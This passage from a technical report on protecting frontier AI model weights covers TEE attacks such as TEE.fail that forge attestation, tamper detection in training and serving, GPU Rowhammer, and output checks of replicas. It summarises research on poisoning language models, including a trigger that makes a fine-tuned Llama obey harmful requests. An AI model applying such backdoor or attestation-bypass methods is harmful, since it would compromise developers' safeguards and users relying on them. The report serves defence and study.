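Starting replicas takes longer too. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier research in which confidential mode slowed swapping one model for another. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from the processor to an accelerator at 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 normally, though confidential mode reached about 10 in another of their tests. If 16 accelerators share the invented model, each must load 125 GB. That would take 36 seconds at the slowest rate instead of 2.4, which is tolerable for a replica that then runs all day.

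#### Training across many machines

A 13% increase would lengthen a 90-day training run to about 102 days, and a 24% increase to about 112. Asad and Grunseid attribute the extra time entirely to encrypted traffic between accelerators and recommend 16-bit training in confidential mode.

The overhead for a large training run is probably higher, because these tests stayed within one server. In large clusters, accelerators usually send data directly to the network, bypassing the processor. Confidential mode blocked this on the tested server, so the data would have to go through the processors at both ends. The invented model could have this problem even in serving, because eight B200s have less than 1.5 TB of usable memory in total. A replica with 16-bit weights would need a second server, although a 1 TB version would fit on one.

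A rough calculation shows how much this could slow training. Each accelerator in the invented run sends about 62.5 GB per step to average its gradients with those of the other groups. At 51.6 GB per second, this takes 1.2 seconds. At the 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted transfers, it takes more than six seconds of a ten-second step, and at 3.5 GB per second it takes 18 seconds. Software could do some of the transfer while the accelerators compute, but the delay would still be hard to ignore.

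The same restriction would affect reinforcement learning, because the fastest ways of sending new weights to inference engines write directly from one accelerator's memory to another's across the network. A new standard called TDISP should eventually let accelerators and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected boundary, but the tested server did not support it. There seem to be no published measurements of confidential training across many servers, so a developer planning a frontier run has good evidence that the overhead of confidential serving is acceptable but very little evidence about training at that scale.

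### Physical attacks on protected hardware

Confidential computing protects weights from a machine's administrators much better than from someone who can open the machine while it is running. *AMD SEV-SNP* explicitly assumes that whoever houses the hardware will not physically attack the chips, but it doesn't trust whoever runs the software that divides the machine between customers. A cloud provider usually houses the hardware and runs that software, so the design would stop a curious administrator but perhaps not the executive-ordered theft that Anthropic's critic described.

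Two attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, show that this is a practical concern. Both can extract secrets from protected environments. They require an attacker to install a device between a server's main memory and the slots that hold it, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against them.

TEE.fail, by researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the more worrying attack for model weights. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it used equipment costing less than $1,000 and worked against both Intel's and AMD's protections. In some cases, the researchers extracted the secret keys that sign attestation reports, even from fully updated machines.

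Someone with such a key can forge a report. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers also used extracted keys to compromise NVIDIA's system, so that AI workloads could run without any protection. An attacker might use this to get a developer's key system to accept an unprotected machine as safe and release the key to the weights, without having to break into the accelerator's memory.

The developer's list of expected devices should stop a thief who buys a similar server and extracts its attestation key, but not a technician who extracts the key from a machine on the list. The equipment costs less than $1,000, which a criminal group can afford, so the main obstacle is getting physical access to a listed machine.

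Intel and AMD do not plan to release fixes for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. This fits their position that physical attacks are outside what these products are meant to stop, but it leaves developers to deal with the problem themselves. *TEE Anchor* says a full fix would require changes to the memory encryption built into the processor, so a software update could not repair existing machines. It adds that machines in tightly guarded data centres are more resistant, because an attacker has to install the device in person.

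Physical security therefore matters even when the hardware encrypts everything. In a developer's own data centre, with guards and at least two people in the room, confidential computing adds useful protection against remote attackers and dishonest administrators. It protects much less well on a customer's premises, where a developer needs it most. By contrast, a thief who opens an encrypted drive in storage finds only encrypted data.

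Some attacks don't need physical access, so guards can't prevent them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. A developer that learns of such an attack has to remove the affected processors from its approved list, or its key system may keep sending keys to machines that only appear to be protected. If those processors run a large part of its service, it also has to replace them or accept less capacity until it can.

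## Tampering with weights and how changes are detected

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the weights, but does not by itself show whether someone has changed them. To detect changes, a developer needs an integrity check, which compares the weights with a value known to be correct. This is easy for a stored file, but a training run has no such value. In inference, a replica may pass the check when it starts and still be using different weights a week later.

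### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file, so that a change to the file shows up as a different number. Suppose a tiny model has the weights 12, 7 and 20. A toy hash could multiply each weight by its position, add the results and keep the remainder after dividing by 31. The sum is 12 + 14 + 60 = 86, so the hash is 24. If somebody changes the 7 to an 8, the sum becomes 88 and the hash becomes 26.

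The toy hash would catch accidental changes, but an attacker could get past it by changing the weights to 14, 6 and 20, which also gives 24. Cryptographic hashes prevent this. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

An attacker who can replace the weights file may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it. A digital signature makes this detectable, because signing the new hash requires a secret key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, the developer keeps the number 7 secret and publishes the numbers 3 and 33. To sign the hash 24, the developer raises 24 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 18. Anyone can check this signature by cubing 18, dividing by 33 and confirming that the remainder is 24. An attacker whose altered weights have the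 hash 26 needs a different signature, which can't be calculated without the secret number. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the 7, so real keys are hundreds of digits long.

### Stored files

The weights in an archived file should never change, so one signed hash is enough for as long as the file exists. A processor core that hashes 2 GB per second would take about 17 minutes to hash the invented model's 2 TB. A developer can save time by hashing the shards in parallel and signing the list of their hashes. Signing the whole list also stops an attacker from swapping in a genuine shard from an earlier checkpoint unnoticed.

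The check is only as trustworthy as the reference value it compares the weights against. Someone who can use the signing key can sign altered weights, so the key needs the same protection as a decryption key, including approval by two people. An old model with a known flaw keeps its valid signature, so the signed record should include the model's name and version, and a machine should load only the version it expects.

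Converting a model to lower precision changes nearly every number in the file, which could hide a malicious change. A second team can repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the hashes, as long as the conversion program always gives the same result.

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, but not that the file was sound at the time. If the weights already contained a backdoor, they would still pass the check. A checkpoint that nobody has tampered with may also be the wrong one to serve. Guo and Tomlinson warn that developers can accidentally put incorrect or unapproved models into production, and recommend that a person give final approval. A developer could enforce this by signing checkpoints and released models with different keys, so that serving machines reject an unfinished checkpoint even if its signature is valid.

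### Weights that change at every step

The hypothetical training run updates its weights 8,640 times a day. A developer can know the correct hash after a step only by carrying out the step, so the developer has to check what goes into the run and test samples of what comes out.

With code signing, machines run only a training program that the developer has signed, but the signature also covers any malicious code added before signing. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of PyTorch, a popular framework for building AI models, which attackers targeted in December 2022 through a malicious component called torchtriton.

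**Records of data and settings.** The training software logs the code version, settings, random seeds and the data used at each step. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to track data from its arrival to its "ultimate influence on a model's weights". A log can show which documents the run used at each step, but not which of them caused a particular behaviour.

The signature on each checkpoint covers the checkpoint itself, the hash of the previous one and the log of the steps between them. Nobody can then replace an earlier checkpoint without re-signing all the later ones. A restarted run can also verify the checkpoint before loading it.

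A separate cluster can check part of a training run by recomputing it. The cluster loads one signed checkpoint, repeats the logged steps and compares its result with the next checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes, each check covers about 56 steps. A single group of 64 accelerators would need about 39 hours to repeat them, because the original run divided the work among 250 such groups. Three groups working throughout the 90-day run could recheck 1.2% of it.

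Checking 1.2% of the run is enough to catch interference that continues throughout it, because any sample would reveal it. But an attacker may need to alter the weights only once, since every later step builds on the altered version. The chance of checking the 9.3 minutes that contain the change is 1.2%. A single change is therefore harder to catch than the theft that Rinberg and colleagues studied, in which a thief has to alter many answers to get the weights out.

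Rounding differences also build up over 56 steps, so even a result no one has tampered with may not match exactly. An attacker could hide a small change within whatever difference the developer allows. Making every machine add numbers in a fixed order would reduce the rounding differences but probably slow the run.

| What an attacker changes | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| A saved checkpoint | Its signature |
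| The training program, after approval | The program's signature |
| The weights in memory during the run | Recomputing the affected steps |
| The training data, before it reaches the developer | None of these checks |

### Poisoned training data

None of these checks detects poisoned data. The developer's own approved program trains on it, the log accurately records the run, and recomputing the run would reproduce the backdoor.

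Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more poisoned documents to offset dilution in a larger training set. If the invented model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 trillion tokens in total, 0.1% would be about 12 million documents of the length used in the experiments below, which an attacker would struggle to plant.

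Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. The study came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

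The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked reliably with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents contained 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The attack worked on this model even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models further. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

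These results are strong evidence against relying on dilution, but weaker evidence that someone could plant a useful hidden behaviour in a finished frontier model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an AI agent sabotage particular tasks might need many more examples. The invented model is 77 times larger than the largest one tested. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

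The main defence against poisoned data is to screen data before training. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues treats poisoned data as malicious code. All outside data must stay in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review at least a sample of what the screening flags. The developer also records which version of the detector screened which data, so it can rescreen the data when detectors improve.

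Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. If an attacker submitted 25,000 poisoned documents, a filter that caught 99% of them would still let 250 through. But a developer might notice the 24,750 similar rejections and investigate the source.

### Silent hardware errors

Hardware faults can also corrupt weights without an attacker. In *silent data corruption*, a chip makes a calculation error but gives no sign of it. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass their manufacturers' tests. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch these errors, because it stores the wrong number exactly as the chip calculated it.

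*TrainSDC* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Google's Gemini team that such errors could affect training every one to two weeks. At that rate, a 90-day run would have six to 13 of them. Some errors fade as training continues, while others distort later updates and do lasting damage. The size of the initial disturbance does not reliably predict which will happen.

Researchers have only recently begun to publish detailed evidence from real faulty machines. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), which describes itself as the first study of how real cases affect language model training, used machines flagged as unhealthy in a production fleet. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulated faults instead. Its detector checks for harmful updates, such as those that cause a jump in the model's error, and the software repeats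 the most recent step only after an alarm. This limited the damage and takes much less computation than rechecking random parts of the run, but a careful attacker would avoid causing a jump in error.

Silent hardware errors also make tampering harder to prove when a recomputed stretch of training doesn't match the saved checkpoint. The developer can rerun the calculation on the original machines. A repeated error would suggest a hardware fault, but a correct result wouldn't rule one out, because many faults appear only at certain temperatures or under certain workloads.

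### Replicas that stop matching the file

Inference isn't meant to change the weights, so a serving replica can check their signature when it loads them. This check doesn't detect later changes to the weights in memory, or an operator loading a different model.

The serving software could hash the weights in memory at intervals. This would catch accidental errors, but an attacker who controls the software could make it return the expected hash regardless of what was in memory. Attestation performed only at start-up would also miss later tampering. The inference engines used in reinforcement learning also need a new reference value after every weight update. The trainer could sign this value and send it with the weights.

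#### Memory faults in GPUs

Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips that can let a program change bits in memory it isn't allowed to write to. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate it on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory, and reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing a single bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more errors on four workstation-class GPUs (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). With error correction off, they changed about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 to 758 in four earlier attacks on the same GPU model. The A5000 had the most changed bits, about 378,000 per gigabyte.

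NVIDIA recommends turning on error correction as the main defence. It works on small blocks of memory, probably 16 bytes each, and its effect depends on how many bits in a block are wrong:

| Wrong bits in one block | Effect with error correction on | Blocks found on the four GPUs |
|---|---|---:|
| One | The GPU repairs it | The great majority |
| Two | The GPU detects it, stops and needs a reset | 387 |
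| Three | The wrong data may pass as correct | 2 |

Those counts come from tests with error correction off. When Lin and colleagues turned it on for the A6000, they still caused an average of one unrepairable error an hour, and each can take up to 20 minutes to recover from on a cloud system. They also gained administrator-level control of the machine. They conclude that error correction is not enough and that GPUs need stronger defences.

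The results don't show that someone could do this to a frontier model. All four GPUs use GDDR6, whereas accelerators in large AI data centres often use high-bandwidth memory, which the researchers didn't test. The attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU, for instance as another customer sharing it. A developer that doesn't share its accelerators and runs only signed code on them would block the easiest way to do that. Error correction is still worth having, partly because the GPU counts the errors it repairs, and a sudden rise could be a sign of an attack.

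An attacker limited to this method would probably find it easier to ruin a model than to give it a subtle backdoor, because a backdoor would require changing particular bits in many weights.

#### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A developer can also test a replica by checking its answers, without trusting any software on the machine. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this by recomputing the answers with a trusted copy of the model. Rinberg and colleagues use the same idea to detect stolen weights.

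With a shared seed, the replica and the trusted copy add the same random noise to their scores for the possible next tokens, and each chooses the token with the highest total. If the replica sent token *t* and the trusted copy would have chosen token *u*, the difference is:

δ = z(u) − z(t)

Here z is the trusted copy's score for a token, including the noise. If the trusted copy and the machine being checked chose the same token, δ is zero. This is the case for nearly all tokens from an honest machine. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from machines known to be honest.

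Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using about a million tokens for each configuration. One change they looked for was 4-bit quantisation, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. An operator might do this secretly to save money, although it lowers quality somewhat. The method detected it with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

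Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. Storing the model's working memory of a conversation at lower precision typically took 1,000 to 5,000. When the researchers allowed for several types of GPU, the method could not reliably detect the smallest changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, such as a slightly higher randomness setting, but it could when the checker used the same hardware and software as the replica. A second version compares the model's internal calculations and detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens, but it requires the serving software to record extra data.

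Replicas sometimes run incorrectly for weeks without anyone noticing. Karvonen and colleagues cite two cases, neither of which involved an attack. In one, a bug at Anthropic stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the other, a comparison of companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2 found that some showed only 61–72% similarity to the reference version when using tools.

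The checker needs the weights, so a developer could use the method to audit its cloud partners, but customers of a closed-weight model could not use it. The checks would take little computation, since testing 5,000 tokens from each of the invented model's 500 replicas covers only 2.5 million of the 432 billion tokens the service produces in a day. At a false alarm rate of 1%, about five honest replicas would fail each round, and the developer could retest them with more tokens. The samples should come from real traffic, because a dishonest operator could recognise test requests and send only those to the correct model.

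Backdoors are harder to detect, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't test them. A backdoored replica might give normal answers until a request contained the trigger, so the checker would have to sample one of those requests. Changing the weights to add the backdoor might also shift ordinary answers slightly, which could reveal it over thousands of tokens. If the backdoor came from poisoned training data, the trusted copy would have it too, and the answers would match.

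### Signed code in a Weight Enclave

A developer can make tampering less likely by controlling what may run near the weights. Thiergart and colleagues apply the signed-code rule for Weight Enclaves to individual *operators*, the small programs that each carry out one step of the computation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The accelerator itself must verify the signature on each operator before running it. It must also reject any firmware that its manufacturer hasn't signed, even if an attacker has full control of the host.

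A compromised host could still attempt a composition attack using only approved operators. Suppose one operator copies a block of memory, another converts numbers to a different format and a third places data where the host can collect it. A serving replica could need all three to send out answers. If the host can choose their order and the memory they work on, it could use them to send out the weights instead, and every signature would still be valid.

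Thiergart and colleagues discuss this problem only as a route to theft, but it could also allow tampering. Training needs an operator that adds updates to the weights, and a hostile host could use the same operator on a serving replica to add its own changes. The developer should therefore approve different operators for training and serving, even if one rule about signed code covers both. Some risk would remain, because a replica still needs a way to write weights into memory when it starts.

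Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies, checking the order of operations and approving only larger blocks. Both should suit a replica better than a training run, because a replica repeats the same calculation for every token. Larger blocks don't require the chip maker's help, but they make the software harder to write. Interpretability research is probably the hardest case for either remedy, because researchers often need to read or change parts of a model in ways that nobody has approved in advance.
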